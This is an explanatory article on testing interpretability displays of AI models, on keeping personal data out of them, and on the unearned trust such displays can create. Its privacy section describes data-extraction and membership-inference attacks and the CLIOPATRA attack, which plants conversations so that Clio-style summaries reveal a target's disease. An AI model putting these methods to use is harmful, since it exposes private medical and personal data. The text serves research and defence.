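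*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) tested learned features against a random dictionary of the same width (131,072 features). The researchers decided in advance that they would describe their result differently unless the learned features did significantly better on at least 12 of 16 comparisons. The learned features passed, and the random dictionary did worse than the unprocessed activations every time. Setting the threshold beforehand matters because almost any result can look like a success if researchers choose the threshold after seeing it.

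The tests need checking too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) runs benchmarks on deliberately broken autoencoders and on a perfect one built from known features. If a benchmark's scores don't separate the broken autoencoders from the perfect one, it can't be used to judge those of intermediate quality.

### A deletion test with numbers

Suppose the hospital wants to check a word-by-word heatmap of the message about swollen lips. The message has 22 words, and the model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.30. The heatmap's darkest words are "swollen", "lips", "tablet" and "new", in that order. The hospital deletes them one at a time and records the probability after each deletion. It repeats this with 20 random orders and averages the results. As a baseline that involves no model, it also tries a nurse's list of words that usually matter, which picks out "swollen", "tablet",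 "lips" and "morning".

| Words deleted | Heatmap order | Nurse's list | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Average after deletion | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Average drop | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

The heatmap easily beats random deletion but beats the nurse's list by only 0.02. For this message, a person without the heatmap could have guessed nearly as well which words the model relied on.

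For the insertion test, the hospital starts with the message without the four words, when the probability is 0.01, and puts "swollen" and "lips" back. The probability rises by 0.09 to 0.10, although deleting the same two words had lowered it by 0.26. They matter mostly in combination with the mention of the new tablet, which is still missing. A maker who reports only one of the two tests would give a misleading idea of how much the words contribute on their own.

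Testing a heatmap on one message proves little, because a worthless heatmap would beat a random order about half the time. Even with 100 messages, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a win rate of 60% would be barely distinguishable from luck. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports that attributions of a model's next token beat random orders on 91% of targets under deletion and 78% under insertion. It found that these results had little to do with how nearly the attributions added up to the change in the score, with correlations of only −0.26 and −0.22. The paper also says that the test must measure the same quantity the heatmap explains, so a heatmap for one token should not be tested by the drop in the quality of the whole answer.

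The way a tester removes words can change whether an explanation is judged faithful. *ICE* (2026) compared deleting words with replacing them with retrieved text. On Hindi, replacement raised GPT-2's score slightly, from 65.4% to 68.8%, but lowered Llama 3.1's to 35.1%, which *ICE* classes as "anti-faithful", meaning worse than chance. Scores also varied by language and model. With deletion, Llama 3.1 scored 80.8% on French and GPT-2 scored 15.8%. A hospital should use at least two ways of removing words and test in every language it serves.

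A deletion test also depends only on how the words are ranked. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that this puts heatmaps that give many words similar scores at a disadvantage, because a little noise changes the ranking. *Noiser* (2025) uses a gentler test that masks part of each word's vector in proportion to its attribution. This test suits heatmaps whose shades are meant to show the size of each attribution, and plain deletion suits displays that only name the top few words.

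### Changing the part that the display names

To test word grids, feature pages and circuit graphs, researchers change an activation instead of deleting a word. A good test also checks what should stay the same. In a fact-editing test, Korznikov and colleagues put feature values from "Tokyo" into a sentence about Paris. The edit succeeds if the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. An edit that merely disrupts the model would change both answers.

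Makelov and colleagues (2023) argued that even a clean edit can mislead, because an intervention on a direction can work by activating a route that the model doesn't normally use. They called this an "interpretability illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answered that this definition is too broad because it can also count intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attributed the practical examples of illusions to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

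The maker of a display can test both adding a direction and removing it without settling this dispute, and the two tests together give stronger evidence than either alone. If a route is normally inactive, adding its direction may change the answer, but removing it from an ordinary run should make little difference. When removal has no effect, the maker should claim in the caption only that the part *can* change the answer, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

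### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

An explanation that fits the examples used to make it may fail on others. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem with "neuron 221", one of the 768 coordinates of BERT's final vector. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

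Each collection on its own suggested a neat label that was wrong for the other collections. To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set came from a neuron, a random direction or a random draw.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
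| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets. The hospital could do this by checking its "kidney failure" feature on patients' messages as well as discharge notes.

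Feature visualisations have a related weakness. These are artificial pictures that software adjusts until they activate a chosen unit of an image model as strongly as possible. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a circuit that made a unit's visualisation show any picture they chose, including the Mona Lisa, while the unit responded to photographs as before. The model's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

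The previous test used a deliberately sabotaged model, so the researchers also tested an ordinary one. At each layer, they compared how the model processed visualisations and real photographs, on a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. For roughly the first two thirds of the layers, a visualisation of a class scored close to 0 against photographs of that class, which means the model was processing the two kinds of picture quite differently.

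They also proved that knowing which inputs activate a unit most, and how strongly, isn't in general enough to predict its response to another input, because some other unit will always share the same extremes and behave differently in between. The practical test is to hide some inputs from whoever writes the explanation, then ask readers to predict what the model will do with them. A second group should make the same predictions without the display, because people may guess correctly from common sense.

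### Repeating the display

A display should stay consistent when it is generated again. For a written explanation, this means asking the model more than once, because *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's reasons can vary between runs, as its answers can. It adds that asking for a reason may change the decision itself, so the hospital should compare ratings made with and without that request before it presents the stated reason as the cause.

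Testing whether features are stable requires training the autoencoder again. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) does this five times with image models, pairs up the features, and checks whether removing a feature has the same effect as removing its partner. Matching directions are not enough, because in one of the paper's checks, shuffled copies kept the directions of every pair identical even though the features' activations had changed. Two-dimensional maps also need to be rerun to test their stability.

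The stability test should come last, because it is the easiest one for a display to pass without being true to the model. An edge detector passes it by drawing the same outline of an image every time, even though it doesn't use the model.

### When two accepted methods disagree

Two methods can each behave as designed and still rank the same inputs differently. Take the function

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, 1) + 0.2\,x_2$$

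at $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$. Raising $x_1$ a little changes nothing, so multiplying each input by its gradient gives attributions of 0 and 0.2. Setting each input to zero in turn lowers the score by 1 and 0.2. The first method ranks $x_2$ higher and the second ranks $x_1$ higher. Neither has made a mistake, because one measures the effect of a small change and the other the effect of removal.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such conflicts between explanations. The paper then defines several measures of agreement. If one method ranks "lips", "swollen" and "tablet" as its top three words, and another ranks "swollen", "lips" and "appointment", they share two of three words, so feature agreement is 0.67. No word holds the same position in both lists, so rank agreement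 is 0.

For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of explanation methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on their top 11 words. The highest and lowest agreement both occurred on images, where two methods that score whole regions had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and a similar method had a correlation of 0.001 on single pixels. The models tested were older and smaller than today's language models, but the disagreement comes from the methods, so newer models are unlikely to remove it. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which explanation is correct is usually the wrong question, because each method defines importance differently.

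Practitioners had no good way of choosing between methods that disagreed. In a follow-up study by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted not knowing what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree. This would make displays tidier, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) offers a better way to expose a method's biases. It tests attribution methods on classifiers of meaningless strings of commas and full stops, and finds that the methods favour certain positions or one of the two marks.

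A maker should choose the method by the question, before seeing any pictures. If a clinician wants to know what would happen without a symptom, removal answers that and a gradient does not. The maker should then publish:

- the main heatmap, with the question it answers
- a second heatmap from a different family of methods, since gradient methods often agree with one another
- how many of the top words the two share, and whether they agree on which words raised or lowered the score
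- both methods' results on the deletion test, against random words
- the attributions as numbers, so that others can repeat the comparison.

If there is room for only one picture, it could highlight the words that both methods rank highly and leave pale those that only one ranks highly, with a note explaining why. If neither method does better than choosing words at random, the maker should not publish a heatmap.

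### The case against explanations

Passing these tests does not make an explanation safe to give to the public. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) point out that a good explanation depends on its purpose, reader and context, so no algorithm can supply one that suits everyone. A single decision also has many technically correct explanations, and whoever provides the explanation can choose among them. People tend to trust a convincing explanation, so a poor one can do more harm than a prediction with no explanation.

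They list seven faults: an explanation can be unfaithful, irrelevant, unstable, incoherent, revealing, unnecessary or cherry-picked. The tests in this section catch unfaithful and unstable explanations, but cherry-picking is harder to catch. In one of their examples, a bank tells a rejected loan applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller request. This is true of the model, but the bank hides that the model would also have approved her if she had been a man. The bank's explanation would pass a test that changed the three items it names. To catch the omission, someone has to change the applicant's gender even though the explanation doesn't mention it.

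Martens and colleagues support proposals to make developers disclose the risks of their explanations to regulators in advance, instead of leaving users to check for themselves. Their examples are invented, so they show how explanations can do harm but not how often. They call explainable AI vital but warn against using it indiscriminately.

A common reply is that an imperfect display can still suggest what to test next. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, recommend feature visualisations for exploring a model but not for confirming a claim about it. The reply is convincing for researchers. Natural language autoencoders often invent details, but their descriptions still led Anthropic's team to a real fault in its training data.

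The argument that a display can suggest useful ideas even if it hasn't been shown to be true to the model is much less convincing for an applicant rejected by a bank than for a developer. The applicant can't rerun the bank's model and will probably take the explanation as the reason. The argument also assumes that the display suggests better ideas than a method that takes less effort. This can be tested, and in the AuditBench experiments an AI agent found more hidden behaviours by collecting varied outputs than by using the logit lens or sparse autoencoders. A developer who has the time and access to test a display can keep it in a notebook, labelled as a hypothesis, even if it has failed its tests or hasn't yet had any.

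## Keeping personal data out of displays

A display that passes every faithfulness test can still reveal a patient's diagnosis or a stranger's phone number. The risk is most obvious when a display quotes text that somebody wrote, but heatmaps, bar charts and activation files can also expose personal data.

### Passages on public pages

Lin and Chanin took the passages on Neuronpedia's 36,000 attention-head pages from pile-uncopyrighted, a public collection, and anyone can download them. A collection without copyrighted works can still contain personal data, such as a home address in a forum post. Their announcement does not mention checking the passages for such data.

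Suppose, for illustration, that each page showed 20 passages and one passage in 1,000 contained personal data. The site would show 720,000 passages, and its owners would have to remove 720. Software that caught 95% of these would miss 36. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless passages, somebody would have to read about 7,200 false alarms. Deleting a passage from the site would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

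The personal data would probably be concentrated on certain pages. A feature that responds to phone numbers, for example, would have a page full of them.

### Text recovered from outputs and vectors

Charts that show many model outputs can reveal personal data because language models memorise some of their training text. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of training passages word for word, including names and phone numbers. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT for about $200. These researchers set out to extract text, but a charting tool that samples a model hundreds of times also gives memorised text many chances to appear. Before publishing a chart of the outputs, the hospital should search them for long matches with its own records.

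Text can also be recovered from an embedding, a vector that represents a passage's meaning. Morris and colleagues (2023) reconstructed 92% of 32-token passages exactly from their embeddings. If the hospital published the vectors behind a map of patients' messages, others might be able to reconstruct the messages. A flat map needs only two coordinates per message, so the hospital can keep the full vectors private. It should treat activations with the same care, since natural language autoencoders can turn them into text that mentions personal details.

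### What heatmaps and bar charts give away

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with HIV, membership alone would reveal a diagnosis. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) showed that gradient-based explanations can leak a significant amount of information about membership.

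*DeepLeak* (2026) summarises their reasoning. When a model is confident, small changes to the input hardly affect its output, so the attributions are small. Models also tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. Take a simple model that turns an input $x$ into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-wx})$. Its gradient is

$$\frac{dp}{dx} = w\,p\,(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.60$ this is $0.24w$, and at $p = 0.99$ it is about $0.01w$, or 24 times smaller. Someone who saw both scores might guess that the second record was in the training data. Rescaling every heatmap so that its darkest word has the same shade would hide the difference. Publishing the attributions as numbers, which helps others check a heatmap, would reveal it.

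According to *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a main cause of such leaks is overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely. Explanations made by altering the input resist these attacks better, partly because the altered inputs are unlike real data. But as with deletion tests, unnatural inputs can make the explanation less faithful.

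An attack's average success rate can hide the worst cases. An attack that is right 55% of the time reveals little about any one patient, but one that is nearly certain about ten patients harms those ten. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) therefore looks for attacks that use attributions to identify some training records with few false alarms.

Membership inference is harder on large language models, at least when the attacker has no explanations to use. Duan and colleagues (2024) found that attacks barely beat guessing in most tests on models trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Those models had seen most passages only about once, so the result offers little reassurance to a hospital that trains a model repeatedly on a few thousand notes.

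Explanations can also reveal personal data. Suppose a model adds 0.004 to a patient's risk score for each year of age above the average of 60. The Shapley value for age is then $0.004 \times (\text{age} - 60)$, so a bar of +0.08 reveals that the patient is 80, even if the chart leaves out the age. Real models are rarely this simple, but *DeepLeak* cites attacks that reconstructed private inputs from Shapley values on leading commercial services. *SoK* (2023) describes similar attacks that rebuild a picture from its heatmap and the model's prediction. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input leak more because the input remains visible in the heatmap, as the bird did in the randomisation test. Removing a face from a photograph may therefore not protect the person's identity if the heatmap is still shown.

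Counterfactual explanations are a privacy risk when the "similar case" they show is a real person. Martens and colleagues describe how an attacker could link the details in such an explanation to public information and learn something private about that person. An invented case avoids this risk, but it may combine symptoms that no patient would have together.

### Public text and redaction

The simplest protection for passages is to use text that is already public. This keeps patients' and users' messages out of the display, though public text can still contain personal data. Public text also may not show what the model does in its actual work. A feature that the hospital's model learned from discharge notes might hardly respond to Wikipedia.

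In 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers study how people use Claude. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

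Redaction removes the identifying parts of a real text and keeps the rest. Names and phone numbers are fairly easy to find, but identifying combinations of ordinary facts are harder. In a small town, "a 71-year-old beekeeper on dialysis" may identify one man even without his name. Removing his age, job and treatment would protect him, but readers could no longer tell whether the passage supports the label "kidney failure".

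### Clio: showing usage without conversations

A company that wants to show how people use its model can publish descriptions of groups of conversations instead of examples. Anthropic built a system for this, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe in five steps:

1. A small model answers questions about each conversation, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions are to leave out personal details.
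2. Software turns the answers into vectors and groups similar ones. It discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. A larger model writes a title and a short description for each group, again without personal details. Another check removes descriptions that contain private information.
4. A model sorts the groups into broader categories, because there may be thousands of them.
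5. Analysts explore the result as a map or a tree, which they can colour by features such as language.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages, it put 94% in the right broad category. When it was run on a million real conversations, the most common kind of task it identified was web and mobile app development, at just over 10%.

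Tamkin and colleagues measured privacy by having a model rate text from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 means the text identifies a person, and a 3 means it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people. They counted ratings of 1 and 2 as private. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw text was private. The rate fell to about 1.5% after the first step, and none of the group descriptions scored below 4.

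This result is encouraging, but its strength depends more on the number of descriptions than on the number of conversations. If each group held 100 conversations, the figure used in the paper's cost estimates, there would be about 50 descriptions. Finding no leaks among 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The test also relied on a model to judge privacy. That model was 98% accurate on examples written for the purpose, but it may miss some of the same private details as the models that wrote the descriptions.

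Clio's privacy protections prevent it from showing rare behaviour, even when a single case would be important, and may cause it to miss discussions of particular public figures or organisations. Anthropic therefore uses a looser version for safety work, without the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can trace those results back to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that employees have no access to raw conversations, but this describes the stricter version. Users should know that both versions exist.

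### An attack on a copy of Clio

The published tests measured what Clio reveals when nobody is attacking it. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested what happens when an attacker plants conversations designed to make the summaries reveal another person's private information. They attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, using 100 invented medical conversations mixed with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the target's disease.

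Guessing from those facts alone succeeded 22% of the time. The attack raised this to 39% when Claude models ran the copy and to 81% when Qwen models did. The attacker could also choose to answer only when a summary revealed the disease. With Claude models, this produced answers for 17 of the 100 targets, all of them correct. This leak is worse than an improved guess because the attacker can be sure of the answers.

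The attack was much weaker on larger datasets. With 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, it revealed the disease of two of 100 targets, and both answers were correct. Two cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

The privacy check flagged none of the 163 descriptions revealing a disease that Annamalai and colleagues collected across all the models they tested. More than half received the top privacy score, because they contained no names and the checking model classed age, gender and symptoms as ordinary details. The first step had also left in much of what it was supposed to remove. Claude's summaries contained the disease in 49% of the medical conversations before any attack.

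Anthropic does not consider planted conversations a serious risk. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) argues that an attacker would not know in advance what question a study asks or which weeks it covers. The planted conversations would also have to be selected at random from a very large amount of traffic. If a study sampled one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would have to plant about 50,000 to get 50 into the sample, and the target's own conversation would have only a 0.1% chance of being included.

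Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious users reportedly already send conversations in such numbers, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances may know a study's design. Their reply addresses the argument about planning but not the one about the target's small chance of being selected. An attack on one chosen person therefore seems unlikely to work on the real system, though someone who targeted thousands of people might succeed with a few.

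Anthropic also paid for an outside check. A team at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit to try to identify users from the published descriptions, but identified no one. The team did link one group to a popular open-source program, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially as a result. The check is good evidence about those files but not about planted conversations, which the company had judged impractical.

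### Small groups and added noise

Minimum group sizes are easy to explain and apply, but readers can sometimes work out a hidden count by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, a table shows that 70% of 100 conversations had low frustration and 29% had medium frustration, so the one remaining conversation must have had high frustration. Anthropic does not treat this as a harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or group.

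*iLBA* (2026) presents a method for rounding totals in tables where several small counts add up to a total. With a threshold of 5, any true total from 16 to 20 normally appears as 18, so readers can't use subtraction to find an exact small count. The published total is off by at most two in this case.

These rules disadvantage small groups most. If only eight of the hospital's patients speak Georgian, a fairness chart with a minimum group size of 20 will omit them, along with any evidence that the model serves them badly. Correll (2018) points out in *Ethical Dimensions of Visualization Research* that leaving people out of data has consequences too. One of his examples is software that works poorly on darker skin because the standard test images contained too many white faces. The hospital could combine several years of data until the group is large enough, or show the small count only to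 an auditor.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a rule of thumb. The system adds random noise so that one record can hardly change what it publishes. If $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ in one record, then for every possible output,

$$P(\text{output} \mid D) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\text{output} \mid D')$$

Many systems also allow a tiny probability, $\delta$, that this limit fails. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy and more noise. For a simple count, the typical error is about $1.4/\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the error is about 14 people, which hardly matters in a group of 5,000 but makes a count of 12 useless.

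*Urania* (2025) applies this to a system like Clio. A model picks keywords from each conversation, and the system adds noise when it groups the conversations and counts the keywords. The privacy guarantee holds even if the model ignores its instructions. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version set up to be especially vulnerable and measured how often the diseases the attack named were correct.

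| Models running the system | Clio | Urania, $\varepsilon = 50$ | Urania, $\varepsilon = 25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100% | 65% | 48% |
| Llama | 100% | 58% | 35% |
| Gemma | 100% | 71% | 15% |
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 51% |

Noise helped because the attacker could no longer trust the answers. But at $\varepsilon = 25$ the formula allows one record to make an output 72 billion times more likely, so the protection in the table comes from how this attack works rather than from a meaningful guarantee. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ would protect people properly but make the results even less useful, and *Urania* already covers fewer topics than a system without noise. *Urania* protects each conversation separately, so somebody who discusses the same illness in 30 conversations gets less protection.

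*SHIP* (2026), which compares several systems with such guarantees, notes another drawback of earlier methods, which mostly publish each attribute separately. A reader might learn that 8% of conversations are medical and 5% are in Spanish, but not how many of the Spanish ones are medical, which is the kind of comparison a fairness audit needs.

### Confidentiality and outside checking

The best argument for withholding data is that a leak can't be undone. A patient whose data appears on a public feature page gains little from it, could lose a great deal, and was never asked for consent. Secrecy can also protect people from crime. Martens and colleagues imagine a card company that explains its fraud warnings by mentioning round amounts and unusual foreign transfers, so fraudsters learn to avoid both.

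However, private data may contain errors that outsiders cannot find, so readers of a published chart have to take its labels largely on trust. Anthropic admits that when a badly worded question produces misleading categories, the mistake is hard to catch because no one can read the conversations. Its descriptions also tend to exaggerate problems, so ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same conversations produce different groups.

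The company that holds the data also decides what counts as confidential. Anthropic's agreements with three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, let it review their work for user privacy, information that would help people misuse Claude, accuracy, and its own confidential information. The teams are allowed to publish findings that embarrass the company. Anthropic altered or removed less than 5% of the groups in each study and told the researchers why. These are good terms for a first attempt, but Anthropic's staff made the final decision about what to share, and "confidential information" could cover a great deal.

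Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic have a specific reason for not revealing how many groups Clio makes, since the number would show how much coordinated abuse could go unnoticed. For privacy, however, they assume in their appendix that an attacker knows how the whole method works. This is sounder than relying on secrecy, because a protection that fails once people understand it is weak. By that standard, companies should publish their minimum group sizes.

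Asking who could safely see the data is one way to test a claim of confidentiality. Concern for patients is a good reason to keep their notes off a public website, but a much weaker reason to refuse a vetted auditor who works on the hospital's premises and takes no data away. A company that refuses both publication and this kind of audit probably has a motive other than its users' privacy.

This kind of tiered access would also help with the hospital's page for the "kidney failure" feature. The public page could show invented notes, clearly marked as invented. An auditor could draw 200 of the 5,000 places where the feature is active in the real records and judge whether each one fits the label. If 170 did, the page could report that an independent auditor found the label right in 85% of cases, give or take 5 percentage points. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, but they would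 no longer depend on the hospital's choice of examples, and no patient's words would appear on the page.

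## Presenting a display without creating unearned trust

A display can represent the model accurately, protect privacy and contain no false statements, yet still persuade people to trust a model that doesn't deserve it. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested this in July with a model that nobody should trust, in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*.

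### An unfair rule behind an impressive dashboard

Correll and colleagues built a deliberately unfair model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam, which they need to practise law in the United States. It predicts that every Black man will fail and that everyone else will pass. On records of about 20,000 people who took the exam in the 1990s, its predictions were right 93.7% of the time. Its accuracy was this high only because nearly everyone passed, and predicting that everybody would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

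The experiment had 83 paid online participants. Each of them reviewed eight candidates and judged whether each one would pass, using one of three dashboards:

- **Baseline** (28 people) showed the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and the name of the prestigious university whose computer scientists had developed the model.
- **Model** (27 people) added statistics about the model's accuracy.
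- **Everything** (28 people) also added histograms of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates.

People who saw the fullest dashboard agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. Over-reliance, which the paper reports as a share of errors, was 89.3% compared with 75.3%. Average trust was 16.8 with the barest dashboard, 20.1 with the accuracy statistics and 25.3 with the fullest dashboard. Only the gap between the barest and the fullest was statistically significant. People were more satisfied with the fullest explanation (34.2 compared with 26.4).

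No participant worked out the whole rule, and only three identified part of it. With the most basic dashboard, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem involving race or gender, and fewer did with the other two dashboards. One participant wrote, "It's fair in that it has no racial or gender bias."

Every item on the dashboard was accurate, but several could lead readers to a false conclusion. The accuracy score was shown without a comparison. The histograms covered grades and test scores, which suggested that the model used them. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions. Most Black men passed the exam, so a reader could see the profile of one who had passed without learning that the model would have predicted that he would fail.

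### How far the result reaches

The sample was small, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The model was a two-part rule, not a foundation model, and the participants had no stake in the outcome. A clinician responsible for a patient might read more carefully, or might have less time to read.

The design also can't show which item caused the harm, because the fullest dashboard added histograms and similar candidates at the same time. All three dashboards named the university, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of that name either.

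The extra material in the dashboards clearly made people follow and trust the model more, but it may not have made the model seem much fairer. Participants rated the model on gender bias, overall bias, ethics and fairness across race, and the choice of dashboard made no significant difference to the first three. On race, the average rating was 3.9 out of 7 with the barest dashboard and 4.8 with each of the others. That difference had a p-value of 0.035, which would not be significant after the usual correction for testing four questions.

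### Fairwashing

Fairwashing means explaining an unfair model in a way that makes it look fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), who introduced the term in *Fairwashing*, showed that an explanation can agree with most of a model's decisions and still hide its unfairness.

They trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They measured unfairness as the gap between the shares of men and women whom the model predicted to be high earners:

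$$\text{unfairness} = \big|P(\text{high} \mid \text{man}) - P(\text{high} \mid \text{woman})\big|$$

The model's gap between men and women was 13 percentage points for the people whose results were being explained. Software then searched for short lists of if-then rules that imitated the model but treated men and women more alike. The selected list matched 90.8% of the model's decisions but had a gap of 5.8 percentage points. A company could show an auditor this list as a summary of its model, and the auditor would see less than half of the real gap.

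Rules that match the model in 90.8% of cases can still shrink the gap between men and women by 7.2 points. They could do so by agreeing with the model about every man and differing on only 7.2% of women. An auditor who receives a simplified explanation should therefore ask how often it matches the model for each group, and in which direction the mismatches go.

Explanations of single decisions were even easier to manipulate. The researchers took 2,634 women whom the model had predicted to be low earners and had treated unequally compared with similar people. For each woman, they found a rule list that gave the same prediction but showed no gap among people like her.

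A follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found that such explanations also work for people they were not made for, and can carry over to other models. This makes them hard to detect in practice. The paper proposes measuring the range of unfairness among all the explanations that match a model closely. If the range is wide, any single explanation is weak evidence of whether the model is fair. Auditors who can query the model can check more directly by ignoring the summary and comparing the model's decisions on matched cases.

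### Empty explanations and honest mistakes

Some explanations, which researchers call empty or placebic, persuade without containing any relevant information. *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs* (Wall, Matzen and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which placebic explanations raised trust as much as informative ones did. Readers apparently responded to simply being offered a reason.

Wall and colleagues introduced the term "trust junk" for displays that raise trust but have no meaningful connection to the model or its data. Applying the term to the bar exam experiment broadens the definition, because an accuracy score does describe the model. The broader definition is useful because many companies publish an accuracy score without a comparison, while few would publish a meaningless chart.

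A display can create unearned trust even when nobody intends it to. Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, distinguish dark patterns, which designers create to trick people, from pitfalls, which are harmful effects that designers did not foresee. In an example from their own work, participants watched videos of three robots carrying food past rolling boulders and lava. The robots behaved identically but explained themselves differently. One displayed only numbers, which were its estimates of how good each possible action was. The numbers had no labels, and participants didn't know which number belonged to which action.

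People trusted the numbers anyway, for different reasons. Those with a background in AI associated mathematics with logical thinking and expected to be able to use the numbers later. They rated this robot as more intelligent, although they found it the hardest to understand. People without that background took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them. The researchers had shown the numbers in good faith and expected neither reaction.

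Displays of foundation models are full of numbers that could have the same effect. A clinician who sees "+0.24" beside a symptom may trust the rating more without knowing what the number measures. Ehsan and Riedl recommend studying how different readers react, training designers to look for pitfalls, and building displays that make people stop and think, for example by having them consider what would happen if one fact were different. They offer these as starting points and did not test them.

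### The call for healthy skepticism

If accurate displays can create unearned trust, raising trust is a poor goal for their designers. Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Healthy skepticism in AI*. They point out that research on visualising AI models has explicitly aimed to increase trust, partly on the assumption that people would be reluctant to use AI, but many people now rely on it too much.

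Their evidence comes mainly from their own projects. Marai's group built a model that predicts how patients with head and neck cancer will respond to treatment. The group saw clinicians trust the model's predictions unconditionally, including some the group knew were wrong. The display included a gallery of similar patients, which the people who helped build the model liked. Other users didn't open it or see its value. Marai and colleagues compare this with spam filters, which most people use without wanting to know how they work.

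They therefore argue that a warning must be visible without a click, since someone who already trusts a model has no reason to explore it. Their agenda has five parts:

1. Make models more transparent without requiring interaction.
2. Show where a model fails, for example in a gallery of its mistakes.
3. Show its current limits, including how uncertain it is.
4. Show when its performance declines because the world has changed since training.
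5. Do all this without getting in the way of people's work.

Presenting a display without creating unearned trust may be the hardest part. For the cancer display, the designers found that plain text warnings were too much like the disclaimers people ignore, while more prominent markers hid the prediction. They chose a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon to show how much data supported the recommendation. They also put a second prediction, based on the most similar patients, beside the first to make clinicians pause.

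The article is an opinion piece that poses research questions, and it reports no experiment on whether such designs work. Its cases are mostly medical and come from people who want more research of this kind. But the bar exam result supports its central complaint, because the worst dashboard did best by the old standard of trust and satisfaction.

### When explanations help

Explanations sometimes improve decisions, so leaving them out is not the obvious remedy for unearned trust. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations alone did not reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it. However, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites work in which easily understood explanations reduced it, and *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people notice when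 an AI was wrong.

A cost-benefit account can reconcile these findings. It holds that people use an explanation to check an answer when that takes less effort than working the answer out themselves. On this account, the fullest bar exam dashboard was bad because it took effort to read and because even a careful reader could not have found the rule in it.

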